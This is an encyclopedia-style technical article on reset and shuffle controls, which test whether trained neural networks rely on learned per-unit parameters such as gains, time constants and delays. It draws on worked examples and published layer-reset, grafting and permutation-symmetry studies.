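# Reset and shuffle controls: testing whether a trained network uses the parameters its neurons have learned

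## What per-unit parameters are and what it means for a network to use them

Reset and shuffle controls test whether a trained neural network depends on certain learned numbers that each belong to a single neuron. Researchers change these numbers in the trained network and measure how much worse it performs.

An artificial neural network computes its output by passing numbers through many small elements called units, or neurons. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function to the sum and sends the result on. Each connection has its own adjustable weight. The weights usually start at random values, and training changes them in many small steps, each chosen to reduce the network's error on a set of examples. Researchers often save copies of all the adjustable numbers at intervals, called checkpoints. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019)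 number their checkpoints from 0, so checkpoint 0 holds the starting values and the last checkpoint holds the finished model.

Some networks have per-unit parameters, which are adjustable numbers that belong to individual units rather than to the connections between them. A gain multiplies a unit's output, a threshold sets how much input the unit needs before it responds, and a delay holds back its signal for a while. In spiking networks, whose units communicate by brief all-or-nothing pulses, a unit can also have a preferred frequency, the rhythm of input that drives it most strongly. Per-unit parameters add little to a network's size, because a fully connected layer of n units has about n² weights but only n gains or n delays. In a network for recognising spoken digits, Perez-Nieves, Leung and colleagues (2021), in *Neural heterogeneity promotes robust learning*, gave every neuron its own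 time constants, which increased the number of parameters by 0.23%.

### The leaky unit

The time constant is the per-unit parameter that researchers study most often in networks that process signals over time, and the leaky unit is the simplest place to see what it does. Abulikemu, Suckling and Mamalakis (2026), in *Intrinsic timescale placement shapes temporal computation and learning in recurrent networks*, write the update of one unit as

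h(t) = (1 − α) · h(t − 1) + α · φ(input at time t), with α = 1 − e^(−Δt/τ)

Here h is the unit's state, Δt is the length of a time step and τ is the time constant. The input is the usual weighted sum, which can include the previous states of other units. The function φ leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to 0. At every step the unit keeps a share 1 − α of its old state and takes a share α from the new input. A larger τ makes α smaller, so the state changes more slowly.

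In their memory tasks, Abulikemu and colleagues used steps of 20 milliseconds and time constants from 40 to 640 milliseconds. At each step, the fastest unit replaces 39% of its state and the slowest replaces 3%. If the input stops, the fastest unit has less than 1% of its state left after 200 milliseconds, while the slowest still has 73%. The state of a fast unit therefore mostly reflects the latest input, while that of a slow unit is a running average that reaches back half a second or more.

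Other studies use slight variants of this model. Yamaguti and Nakamura (2026), in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, train the leak rate 1/τ directly. Huebotter, Lanillos and colleagues (2025), in *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning*, use a spiking version. The state leaks in the same way, but when it reaches a threshold, the unit emits a pulse and the state drops by the threshold value. They train the logarithm of τ, which keeps τ positive.

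Researchers train such values because a mixture of fast and slow neurons can help when the timing of the input carries information. Perez-Nieves and colleagues started all neurons of a spiking network at the same time constants and compared training the weights alone with training the time constants as well. Training both raised accuracy from 71.7% to 82.7% on spoken digits and from 49.7% to 56.6% on a set of spoken commands. On handwritten digits, where timing matters little, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 96.6%. *Exploiting heterogeneous delays for efficient computation in low-bit neural networks* (2025) reports that trainable delays improved results on four datasets of sounds and gestures, and that they increased accuracy more per added parameter than extra weights would.

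### Why the learned values do not settle the matter

Plotting the time constants after training shows whether they changed, but a change is only weak evidence that the network uses them. Training adjusts a parameter whenever a small change in it would reduce the error given the current weights. For example, a unit's gain may increase early in training, and the weight on the unit's output may later shrink to 0. The gain is then far from its starting value but no longer affects the network's output.

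Other changes to the parameters have no effect on the output. *Learned, Relied Upon, or Necessary?* (Liu, 2026) shows this for a network that learns a matrix for each connection, and the same argument applies to per-unit parameters. A message x passes through a d-by-d matrix T, and a final layer with weights w turns the result into a score, wᵀTx. The score depends on T only through the product Tᵀw, which has d entries, while T has d². T can therefore change in d(d − 1) independent ways without altering the score of any message, or 56 out of 64 for an 8-by-8 matrix.

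The distance a parameter has moved is also a poor guide to its importance. When Zhang and colleagues reset whole layers of a small image classifier to their starting values, the harm to performance was not obviously related to how far the layer's weights had moved. Huebotter and colleagues found something similar for time constants in spiking controllers for a simulated robot arm. A histogram of the learned values shows much the same drift towards shorter time constants whether they started at 10 or 20 milliseconds. With a 20-millisecond start, networks with fixed time constants performed worse, and fast learning of the time constants closed the gap. Learning them made little difference when they started at 10 milliseconds.

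An orderly pattern in the learned values is more persuasive than the mere fact that they changed during training, since noise rarely produces order. Perez-Nieves and colleagues found that training produced similar distributions of time constants from identical and from random starting values, and they took this as a sign that the distribution was optimal. This is decent evidence that training pushes in a consistent direction, but it does not show how the finished network would perform with other values. In *FiTS*, a paper on spiking neurons with trainable preferred frequencies, Choi and Chung (2026) draw a similar inference from a parameter that sets how much of a neuron's signal goes through a timing filter. The learned settings lie between "none" and "all", and Choi and Chung conclude that the neurons use both routes. Such settings do mean that the signal takes both routes, but their distribution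 cannot show whether accuracy depends on the split.

Yamaguti and Nakamura trained 20 networks of 100 units to switch between four rhythms on command, and the learned time constants were related to the rhythms. In the fastest rhythm, 30 to 50 cycles per second, units with short time constants oscillated most strongly (the rank correlation between time constant and amplitude averaged −0.82). In the slowest, 4 to 7 cycles per second, the correlation was only −0.15. The researchers call this link correlational and tested it by holding some units at their average output. Doing this to the fastest tenth of the units eliminated the fastest rhythm, while doing it to the slowest tenth left a median of 96% of that rhythm's power.

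That experiment shows that the units have a causal effect. It cannot isolate the effect of the time constant, because silencing a unit removes everything the unit contributes, including the effect of all its weights. Isolating that effect requires changing the time constant while leaving the unit running.

### Changing the values and measuring the drop

A reset control puts the chosen per-unit parameters back to their own starting values and leaves every other parameter at its trained value. A shuffle control deals the learned values out again at random among the units, so that the set of values stays the same and only the assignment changes, that is, which unit holds which value. (Resetting neurons during training, to keep a network able to learn, is a different practice with the same name.)

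In both controls the researcher measures the altered network as it stands, with no further training. This is frozen evaluation, and the quantity of interest is

drop = S(p, w) − S(p′, w)

where p stands for the per-unit parameters as training left them, p′ for the same parameters after the reset or the shuffle, w for all the other weights, and S for a score such as accuracy on examples that the network did not train on. The same w appears in both terms, so the change in p alone accounts for the difference. If the measure is an error, where lower is better, the subtraction runs the other way. Liu uses the same formula for matrices on connections.

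What a drop supports depends on which of three claims one has in mind. Liu calls them Learned, Relied Upon and Necessary:

- Training changed the parameter. A comparison of the first and last checkpoints is enough to show this.
- The finished network relies on the parameter's value. This is the claim that a drop supports.
- The task needs the parameter, in the sense that a network solves it better when it can learn the parameter than when it cannot. Testing this takes matched retraining, which means training a restricted network from scratch under the same conditions.

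When researchers in this literature describe a parameter as "causally used", they usually mean that the finished network relies on it. After a reset of the preferred frequencies lowered accuracy, Choi and Chung wrote that the learned values remain "active components of the trained computation", which is a fair claim about reliance. It is harder to show that a network needs its learned values, and any such finding is relative to the alternatives that someone has tried. Liu counts the learned matrices as necessary only if the full network beats all seven retrained replacements in the comparison, and notes that a stronger eighth could change that conclusion.

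### Two gains that a network relies on and does not need

A network with two units is enough to pull reliance and need apart. Its output is

a1·g1·x1 + a2·g2·x2

where g1 and g2 are the gains of the units and a1 and a2 are the weights on their outputs. The target is x1 + x2. The inputs x1 and x2 are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The output then misses the target by (a1·g1 − 1)·x1 + (a2·g2 − 1)·x2. In the average of the square the cross term vanishes, because the inputs are independent with mean 0, and what remains is

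mean squared error = (a1·g1 − 1)² + (a2·g2 − 1)²

Suppose both gains start at 1 and training ends with gains of (2, 0.5) and weights of (0.5, 2). Each unit's gain times its weight equals 1, and the error is 0. With two units, the only shuffle that changes anything is a swap.

| Network | Gains | Weights | Products | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | (2, 0.5) | (0.5, 2) | (1, 1) | 0 |
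| Gains reset | (1, 1) | (0.5, 2) | (0.5, 2) | 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 |
| Gains swapped | (0.5, 2) | (0.5, 2) | (0.25, 4) | 0.5625 + 9 = 9.5625 |
| Weights retrained with gains fixed at 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0 |

A network that always answered 0 would have an error of 2. The reset therefore destroys much of what the network had learned, and the swap makes it far worse than always answering 0. Judged by the drop in performance, this network relies heavily on its gains and on each unit having the right one, but the last row shows that it didn't need to learn them.

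This is because the task fixes only the product of each gain and its weight. The second weight grew to 2 because the second gain had fallen to 0.5, so resetting that gain to 1 makes the product 2 instead of 1. Any other pair of numbers with a product of 1 would have worked equally well. If training had left both gains at 1 and changed only the weights, the network would have computed exactly the same function, but a reset would have produced no drop.

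The same thing happens in trained networks. Liu trained networks on a classification task in which the incoming messages already agreed with one another, so the networks didn't need to transform them but could learn to do so anyway. Replacing the learned matrices with ones that leave the messages unchanged cut accuracy from 99.8% to 77.3%, averaged over 20 runs. Classifiers trained without the matrices reached 99.9%.

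A weight can replace a gain exactly, but a time constant is harder to replace. Weights can make a fast unit slow only if units feed back into the network. Suppose a leaky unit receives its own output through a connection of weight v. With no other input, and as long as its state is positive, the update becomes h(t) = [1 − α(1 − v)] · h(t − 1), so the connection reduces the leak from α to α(1 − v). At v = 0.92, a unit with a time constant of 40 milliseconds decays about as slowly as one with a time constant of 640 milliseconds.

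Abulikemu and colleagues measured the extent of this kind of substitution. They compared networks whose units share one learned time constant with networks whose units each learn their own, on a task of recovering signals of different speeds from a noisy mixture. They scored performance on a scale where 0 is a system without memory and 1 is a reference solution. Separate time constants raised the score by 0.257 when the units had no connections among themselves, by 0.029 with fixed connections and by 0.002 with trained ones. In a separate memory task with nine networks, learning the time constants reduced the error by 0.137 when the recurrent weights (those on connections among the units) were frozen, and by 0.001 when they were trained too.

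Whether a task needs a per-unit parameter depends partly on what else in the network can adapt. But learned time constants can still help when the connections are also trained. The spiking networks of Perez-Nieves and colleagues had trainable recurrent weights, and learning time constants improved their accuracy on spoken digits by 11 percentage points.

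## Resetting learned parameters to their starting values

Zhang and colleagues devised the reset control for whole layers of weights. Most of what researchers know about its behaviour therefore concerns layers and larger components, but the steps are the same for a set of gains or time constants:

1. Before training starts, save the value of every parameter (checkpoint 0).
2. Train the network and measure its score on examples that it did not train on.
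3. Choose a subset of parameters and copy their values from checkpoint 0 into the trained network. Leave every other parameter as it is.
4. Measure the score again on the same examples, with no further training, and calculate the drop.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other subsets, and the whole procedure for several networks that start from different random values.

Step 1 has to save the actual starting values, because a new draw from the same random distribution can give a very different result. Step 5 matters because a drop may be specific to one network. Testing that network on more examples measures its drop more precisely but doesn't show how another network would behave.

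### Old random values and new ones

In their simplest experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to recognise the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. It had three layers of 256 units and a final layer with one output per digit. Resetting the first layer ruined the network's performance, but resetting any one later layer barely affected it. They called a layer "critical" if resetting it hurt performance and "ambient" if it did not, though the 2022 journal version replaced "ambient" with "robust". They set no numerical threshold between the two kinds because the contrast was sharp enough without one.

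They also tried re-randomisation, which replaces a layer's parameters with new values drawn from the distribution used to initialise them. Accuracy fell to chance whichever layer they re-randomised.

Neither the old random values nor the new ones contain any information about digits, so the advantage of the old values must come from the other layers. Those layers trained alongside a layer that started at the old values, and they ended up fitted to something close to those values. This fit between parameters that train together is called co-adaptation.

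A network may tolerate resetting a layer better than re-randomising it because a reset keeps part of the layer's computation and moves its weights less. The layer's trained weights are W = W₀ + D, where W₀ holds the starting values and D the changes from training. For an input h, the layer computes W₀h + Dh before its units apply their function. A reset removes Dh and keeps W₀h, which the later layers have trained with since the first step. Re-randomisation replaces both terms with W′h, which is unrelated to anything in the later layers' training. If D is a tenth as long as W₀ and at right angles to it, a reset moves the weights by 0.1 times the length of W₀, and re-randomisation moves them by about 1.4 times that length.

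A harmless reset therefore shows that a layer's starting values are good enough for the rest of the trained network. The layer may still affect the network's output, and the re-randomisation result shows that it does in the digit network. Zhang and colleagues suggest that in a wide network the first layer can do most of the learning while the others act as random projections, mixing their inputs in random proportions that the rest of the network can work with. The average harm from resetting a later layer, over five runs per size, shrank as they made the layers wider, which fits this account. The trend was weaker on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs that is harder to classify.

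Zhang and colleagues found that the contrast between old and new random values mostly disappeared in ResNets, image classifiers built from blocks that each add their output to their input. Blocks that tolerated a reset usually tolerated re-randomisation too. They suggest this is probably because the copied input dominates the sum, so the next block receives much the same signal whatever the weights are. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photographs, many of these blocks became sensitive, especially in the smaller ResNets.

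### One block reset, many blocks frozen

Zhang and colleagues compared resetting a block after training with two ways of training a network so that the block never learns. In one, they froze a group of blocks at their random starting values and trained everything else. In the other, they removed the same blocks and trained what remained. All figures are error rates in percent.

| Dataset | Network | Full network | One block reset | Blocks removed | Blocks frozen |
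|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | ResNet50 | 8.40 | 9.77 ± 1.38 | 9.23 | 11.74 |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet101 | 8.53 | 8.87 ± 0.50 | 9.23 | 9.21 |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet152 | 8.54 | 8.74 ± 0.39 | 9.23 | 9.17 |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 34.74 | 38.54 ± 5.36 | 41.50 | 44.36 |
| ImageNet | ResNet101 | 32.78 | 33.84 ± 2.10 | 41.50 | 36.03 |
| ImageNet | ResNet152 | 31.74 | 32.42 ± 1.55 | 41.50 | 35.75 |

In the ImageNet row for ResNet50, error rises by 3.8 points with resetting and 9.6 with freezing, but these figures are not directly comparable. For the reset column, Zhang and colleagues reset one block at a time, measured the error, and restored the block. They averaged the results over all blocks except the first in each of the network's four stages. For the other two columns, they froze or removed all of those blocks together. ResNet50 has 16 blocks, so the freezing figure describes a network with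 twelve altered blocks rather than one.

A second difference has the opposite effect. When blocks are frozen from the start, the remaining layers can adapt to them during training, but after a reset nothing can adapt. The proper comparison for the freezing column would be a reset of all twelve blocks at once. Zhang and colleagues report that freezing blocks does much less harm than resetting them together.

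The increase in error averages 3.8 points with a standard deviation of 5.36 points, so some blocks in ResNet50 matter far more than others. The error with blocks removed is constant within each dataset because the three networks differ only in how many blocks each stage has, and removing the extra blocks makes them identical.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the ImageNet results that random frozen blocks still help, since removing them gives a higher error. This holds for the two deeper networks. In ResNet50, however, the version with twelve random frozen blocks has an error of 44.36%, compared with 41.50% for the version without them.

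Zhang and colleagues trained all these networks without batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's signal to a standard range, and without weight decay, which keeps weights small. They left both out because both change the weights for reasons unrelated to the task. This raised ResNet50's error on ImageNet from about 25% to 35%. When they put both back, individual layers still differed clearly in how well they tolerated a reset.

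### Harmless resets do not add up

Zhang and colleagues reset layers separately and in groups in a digit network with five layers of 256 units and a final layer. The network tolerated a reset of any single layer above the first, but resetting all five of those layers at once clearly damaged it. Resetting two layers in every three did slightly less damage. Resetting every other layer returned about half the network to its starting values with little harm.

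ResNets on CIFAR10 behaved similarly. ResNet18 performed fairly well when all the blocks after the first in each stage were reset at the same time, but deeper networks did not. As before, resetting every other block instead helped.

These results limit what one can conclude about capacity. Zhang and colleagues argue that if some parameters can return to random values that don't depend on the training data, the network has fewer effective parameters than its size suggests. This argument applies only to parameters that can all be reset together. Subtracting every layer that can be reset on its own would underestimate the number of effective parameters.

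The choice of subset matters even more for per-unit parameters. Resetting the time constants of 100 units one at a time could barely lower performance in each case, even if resetting all 100 together would ruin it. There are about 10³⁰ possible subsets of 100 units, too many to test, so a report should state exactly which parameters were reset together.

### Going part of the way back

A full reset gives one number. Resetting by degrees gives a curve, which shows how close to its starting values a parameter can come before performance suffers. Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2019), in *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks*, move one module, roughly a single layer, along the straight line between its two sets of values:

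θ(α) = (1 − α) · θ₀ + α · θ_F

Here θ₀ is the starting value and θ_F is the final value. The network is intact at α = 1, and the reset is complete at α = 0. Chatterji and colleagues moved a critical module, a tolerant module or the whole network of a ResNet18 toward its starting values. In each case, training error and test error both rose steadily as α fell.

In the two-gain network from the previous section, training moved the gains from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5), and the output weights were (0.5, 2). When the gains are partly reset to (1 + α, 1 − 0.5α), the mean squared error is 1.25 · (1 − α)². Resetting them halfway therefore produces a quarter of the error of a full reset. If the largest acceptable error is 0.05, α must be at least 0.8, so the gains can go back only a fifth of the way.

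Chatterji and colleagues turn this idea into a measure called module criticality. They also add random noise of standard deviation σ to the weights, because a setting that works only at one exact point is fragile. The criticality of a module is the smallest value of

α² · ‖θ_F − θ₀‖² / σ²

for which the average training error stays below a chosen limit, with α and σ both between 0 and 1. The double bars stand for the distance between the two sets of weights. Suppose two modules have each moved a distance of 10. One can go back to α = 0.1 and tolerates noise of 0.5, which gives a criticality of 4. The other can only go back to α = 0.8 and tolerates noise of 0.1, which gives 6,400. Distance alone would rate them as equal, and in the ResNet18 it did not separate critical modules from the rest.

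The measure, summed over all modules, also predicted with some success which of nine kinds of network would do best on new images. Its rank correlation with the gap between training and test error was 0.55 on both CIFAR10 and CIFAR100. The two best older measures reached 0.42 and 0.38 on CIFAR10, and none exceeded 0.33 on CIFAR100. Chatterji and colleagues saw the same division into critical and tolerant modules when they changed the training algorithm or the method of drawing the starting values, so the division is not specific to one training setup.

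Applying the same idea to time constants requires choosing a scale, which a full reset does not. Halfway between 20 and 80 milliseconds is 50 milliseconds on the scale of τ itself, 40 on the scale of its logarithm and 32 on the scale of the leak rate 1/τ. Researchers train networks using each of these scales. The scale affects the shape of the curve but not its endpoints.

Another way to reset a layer by degrees is to use checkpoints saved during training. Zhang and colleagues returned each layer to its values after one pass through the training data, after two, and so on. If returning to checkpoint 5 is harmless and returning to checkpoint 0 is not, the layer's essential changes happened during the first five passes. Unlike the straight line, this route follows values that the network had during training. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (2020) measures module criticality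 along both routes.

Resetting a layer to an earlier checkpoint sometimes does less harm than resetting it to a later one. In ResNet50s with batch normalisation and weight decay, many layers tolerated a return to checkpoint 0 better than a return to checkpoint 1. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training makes large changes at first and partly undoes them later. On CIFAR10, some layers were further from their starting values after one pass than at the end of training, but on ImageNet the connection was not clear.

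### Returning to a pretrained model

Developers often start from a model already trained on a large general dataset, rather than from random values, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower task. A reset then returns parameters to their pretrained values and removes only what fine-tuning added.

Layers in the same network can have different kinds of starting values. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) describes resetting single layers in image classifiers that took only some of their layers from a pretrained model. In vision transformers, the critical layers were often at the boundary between the pretrained layers and the rest. In convolutional networks, they included the final classification layers.

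Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, reset nearly everything and looked for the little that had to stay. They call this grafting:

θ_graft = γ · θ_ft + (1 − γ) · θ_pre

For each parameter, γ is 1 to keep the fine-tuned value or 0 to restore the pretrained one. Researchers fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa on 13 tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, and searched for a small set of parameters to keep. Keeping fewer than 8,500 parameters, at most 0.01% of the model, preserved at least 95% of the fine-tuned performance on every task without retraining. Keeping the same small number of parameters but choosing those that had moved furthest worked much less well, which is more evidence that the distance a parameter moves is a poor guide to its importance.

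The result depends on how the model was fine-tuned. Panigrahi and colleagues used plain gradient descent. With AdamW, a more elaborate and widely used training algorithm, they found no small set of parameters that worked unless they added a penalty on the parameters' total movement. So two models can perform equally well even if one stores its new skill in a few thousand parameters and the other spreads it across many more.

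Their experiments also show why the reset value matters. When they set the other parameters to 0 instead of their pretrained values, even keeping 90% of the model preserved none of the skill. Resetting and zeroing are more alike for weights that start at random values around 0, and *Rethinking the Value of Transformer Components* (2020) treats resetting such weights as a milder form of zeroing them. The two operations usually differ considerably for per-unit parameters. Setting a gain to 0 silences its unit, whereas resetting it to 1 keeps the unit running, and setting a time constant to 0 removes the unit's memory.

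Each unit's bias is a number added to its input, so it acts as a threshold with the sign reversed. In one comparison, Panigrahi and colleagues kept only the fine-tuned biases and reset everything else, which did not preserve the skill. Yet BitFit, which trains only the biases of the pretrained model, performed about as well as full fine-tuning, scoring 92.4% against 92.3% on one task and 87.8% against 88.0% on another. Training the biases alone can therefore be enough to adapt a model, but when every parameter is trained, the changes to the biases account for little of the adaptation by themselves.

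#### Putting one part back and keeping only that part

Panigrahi and colleagues kept a chosen part and reset the rest, while the basic reset control does the reverse. The two can give very different impressions of the same parameters. Liao, Bao and Cao (2026), in *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention*, did both to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They call the basic reset "reversion" and its opposite "retention". For retention they report the recovery, which is the share of the gain from fine-tuning that survives:

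recovery = (score with only the chosen part fine-tuned − pretrained score) / (fully fine-tuned score − pretrained score)

Fine-tuning raised CLIP's accuracy at recognising patterns in financial charts from 13.6% to 98.5%. Liao and colleagues reset the value and output weights, which determine what information passes between parts of an image, and accuracy stayed at 98.5%. When they instead kept only these weights at their fine-tuned values and reset the rest, accuracy was 82.2%, which preserved 81% of the improvement. The first reset alone would have made the changes to these weights look worthless, even though they can produce most of the improvement when no other changes do the same job.

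Some of that 81% is not specific to the value and output weights. Liao and colleagues also kept random sets of changes, with the same number in each layer. Measured by the loss, which also reflects the model's confidence, the random sets recovered 56% of the improvement and the value and output weights recovered 75%. The random sets matched the value and output weights in the number of parameters, but not in how far those parameters had moved.

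The zero drop also depends on using accuracy as the score. After the reset, the correct answer's average lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer shrank from 7.6 to 6.1, but almost every answer was still right, so accuracy did not fall. On a harder task, recognising models of aircraft, the same reset lowered accuracy by 6.1 points.

CLIP also has per-unit gains and biases, in the components that rescale signals between layers. Keeping only their fine-tuned values recovered none of the improvement in accuracy, so they cannot produce the new skill on their own. This is weaker evidence about whether the finished model relies on them. They may also have barely changed, since the chart model trained gently for only three passes through the data.

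#### Two relatives of the reset

*Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025) refines grafting for language models, which process text as a sequence of short pieces called tokens. An ordinary graft applies one mixed model to the whole text. Dynamic grafting switches components between pretrained and fine-tuned weights from one token to the next, so researchers can test where in a sentence, and in which component, a model uses a fact it learned in fine-tuning.

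*Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment that resets all but one type of a trained network's parameters to their starting values, then trains the network on a new task. Keeping the fully connected or the convolutional weights preserved a substantial part of the benefit of earlier training, while keeping only the gains and offsets of batch normalisation preserved little. Because training continues after the reset, the experiment measures how much of a head start the kept values give, not how much the finished network relies on them.

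### Units that start alike and units that start apart

Ordinary weights nearly always start at random values, but per-unit parameters often do not. A researcher may set every time constant to 20 milliseconds or spread them over a range. Resetting the time constants removes all differences between units if they started out equal, but keeps the initial spread if they started out different.

Consider four units that finish training with time constants of 10, 20, 40 and 80 milliseconds.

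| Start | Starting values (ms) | Learned values (ms) | After the reset (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common value | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 10, 20, 40, 80 | 20, 20, 20, 20 |
| Spread out | 12, 18, 44, 76 | 10, 20, 40, 80 | 12, 18, 44, 76 |

If all units start with the same value, any differences between them come from training, and the reset erases them. A drop in performance is then evidence that the network relies on the learned diversity, the change in the average, or both. Here, training raised the average from 20 to 37.5 milliseconds, so the reset also makes the network faster overall. Setting every unit to 37.5 milliseconds would remove the diversity but keep the average, which helps to separate the two effects.

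If the starting values are spread out, the reset removes only the small shifts that training made. The units stay about as varied as before, and each keeps roughly the time constant its weights were trained with. The drop in performance will probably be small even if the network depends heavily on having both fast and slow units. Because the reset hardly changes the time constants, a small drop doesn't show that they don't matter.

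This matters in practice because training can lead to similar values from both kinds of start, as Perez-Nieves and colleagues found for spiking networks. Two laboratories could train networks that end up with nearly identical time constants, apply the same control and report very different drops in performance. A reader needs to know the starting values as well as the learned ones to interpret either result.

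The effect of re-randomisation also depends on the starting values. If every unit started at 20 milliseconds, re-randomisation is identical to a reset because there is only one value to draw. If the starting values were spread out, a new draw gives each unit a value unrelated to its old one, so a fast unit may become slow. Comparing re-randomisation with an ordinary reset is the per-unit version of the experiment on digit layers. If re-randomisation is harmful but the reset is not, the rest of the network has adapted to which units started fast and which started slow.

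## Shuffling learned values among units

If units started with different time constants, a reset can't show whether the network needs its fast units to be fast and its slow units to be slow. A shuffle can. The procedure is the same as for a reset, apart from the change to the trained network:

1. Choose one layer and one kind of per-unit parameter, and draw a random permutation π of the layer's units.
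2. Give unit i the learned value of unit π(i). Leave every weight and every other parameter as it is.
3. Measure the drop, then repeat with new permutations and with other trained networks.

Shuffling keeps the same set of values in the layer, so their mean, variance and extremes don't change. It breaks the pairing between each value and its unit's incoming and outgoing weights. For example, a unit whose incoming weights pick out a rapidly changing signal may now average that signal over half a second, while later units still use weights learned when its output was up to date.

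In a recurrent network, the pairing also involves the connections among the units. In Yamaguti and Nakamura's rhythm-switching networks, the fast units were more strongly connected to one another after training than the slow units were. Shuffling the time constants would move short ones to units that lack those strong connections. Yamaguti and Nakamura silenced units instead, so they did not test this pairing directly.

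When each unit has several parameters of its own, such as a time constant and a threshold, researchers can shuffle them separately or together. Shuffling only the time constants separates each one from its unit's threshold and weights. Applying the same permutation to both parameters keeps each time constant with its threshold and disrupts only their match to the unit's weights.

### Why a shuffle tests the pairing and not the position

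The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary. In a network with one hidden layer, the output is

y = Σⱼ aⱼ · φ(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

where wⱼ stands for the incoming weights of unit j, bⱼ for its bias, aⱼ for its outgoing weights and φ for the function that the unit applies. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out what happens when w, b and a all move together from one unit to another. The same terms appear in the sum in a different order, so the output is the same for every input.

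This is called permutation symmetry, and it also holds in deeper networks. *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* (2026) gives the rule in matrix form, applying the same reordering to the rows of the layer's incoming weight matrix, the entries of its bias vector and the columns of the next layer's matrix. In a recurrent layer, both the rows and the columns of the matrix connecting the layer's units also need this reordering.

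A layer of n units can be ordered in n! ways. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) counts the equivalent versions of a network by multiplying these factorials across the hidden layers, a result it credits to Hecht-Nielsen (1990) and to Chen and colleagues (1993). Two hidden layers of four units each give 24 × 24 = 576 versions. Zhao (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, attributes a significant part of the redundancy in network parameters to symmetries such as the reordering of units.

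When each unit has a time constant, moving that value together with all the unit's weights does not change the network's output. Moving the time constant alone can change the output, but only because it is now paired with different weights. In the two-gain network from the first section, swapping the gains alone raised the error from 0 to 9.5625. Swapping them together with all the weights would exchange the two terms of a sum, so the error would stay at 0.

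Shuffling the learned values while the weights stay fixed is equivalent to keeping the values in place and applying the inverse permutation to the units' complete sets of weights. A unit's number also doesn't identify a matching unit in another network. If two networks start from different random weights and arrive at the same solution, unit 7 may be fast in one and slow in the other, so copying the time constants across by number would amount to a shuffle.

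The symmetry applies only to interchangeable units. In a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter at every position of an image, the channels are interchangeable but the positions within a filter are not. *Interfaces and Modules* notes that reordering these positions produces a different convolution. A shuffle of gains in such a layer should therefore exchange values between channels.

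It is also risky to compare the drop after shuffling gains between networks, because the drop depends partly on how training happened to divide the scale between gains and weights. Some unit functions, such as the one that keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to 0, scale with their input, so that φ(αz) = αφ(z) for any positive α. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* shows that, for these units, multiplying the incoming weights and bias by α and dividing the outgoing weights by α leaves the network's output unchanged. A gain can trade off against the weights in the same way, as in the two-gain network.

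### How far a shuffle moves the values

A random permutation can leave some units with the value they already had. Each of n units has a 1 in n chance of keeping its own value, so on average one unit does, whatever the size of the layer. The probability that every unit gets another unit's value is close to 1/e, or 0.37, for all but the smallest layers. In a layer of 100 units, one unmoved unit hardly matters. But one in 24 permutations of four units changes nothing, as does one in two permutations of two units. For small groups, it is better to discard permutations that leave any unit in place.

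A more serious problem arises when the learned values are nearly equal. Under a random permutation, a unit is equally likely to receive any value in the layer. The average squared change is therefore

average of (p_π(i) − pᵢ)² = 2 · variance of the learned values

and the typical (root-mean-square) change is 1.41 times their standard deviation. If the time constants average 20 milliseconds with a standard deviation of 1, a shuffle typically changes them by only 1.4 milliseconds. The absence of a drop then says little about whether the time constants matter. The same network might fail if all of them doubled, but a shuffle can never test that, because it keeps the average.

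Shuffling and resetting can change the learned values by very different amounts. The four units from the previous section learned time constants of 10, 20, 40 and 80 milliseconds. Shuffling these values typically changes them by 38 milliseconds, and resetting them all to a common starting value of 20 changes them by a similar amount, 32 milliseconds. If the units had started at 12, 18, 44 and 76 instead, the reset would change them by only 3 milliseconds, about a twelfth as much as the shuffle. It would then be unsurprising for performance to drop a lot after the shuffle and only a little after the reset, even if the network were equally sensitive to both kinds of change. Milder shuffles, which limit how far each value moves, reduce this imbalance.

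Shuffling is also a weak test when many units have the same value. For example, if a network rounds its delays to whole time steps, many units share the same delay, and swapping equal delays has no effect. A report should therefore state how much a shuffle typically changes the units' values, as well as the number of permutations.

Most shuffles stay within a layer because layers often learn different distributions. In *DelRec*, Queant, Rançon and colleagues (2025) trained spiking networks with three hidden layers in which each neuron had its own delay. The average delay increased with depth, and the first layer had the widest spread. Shuffling delays across all three layers would give the first layer longer delays on average and the last layer shorter ones. A drop in performance could then come from the changed averages as well as from the reassignment of delays to neurons. For the same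 reason, it makes sense to shuffle separately within groups of units that differ by design, such as excitatory and inhibitory neurons.

### Common and spread-out starting values

If every unit starts with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, shuffling the time constants before training changes nothing. If shuffling them after training lowers performance, training must have given the units different values and made performance depend on which unit has which value. This doesn't show that learning the time constants improved the solution, as the two-gain network illustrates.

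If the parameters start at different values, damage from shuffling doesn't even show that training changed them. Suppose we fix the gains in the two-gain network at 2 and 0.5 from the start and train only the output weights. The weights settle at 0.5 and 2, and swapping the gains does exactly as much damage as before. The finished network is identical to the one that learned its gains, so no test of the finished network alone could tell them apart.

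| Starting values | Are the values trained? | What a drop after a shuffle shows |
|---|---|---|
| Common | No | No drop is possible |
| Common | Yes | Training gave the units different values, and the network relies on which unit has which |
| Spread out | No | The weights have adapted to the assignment |
| Spread out | Yes | The weights have adapted to the assignment, the values have adapted to the weights, or both |

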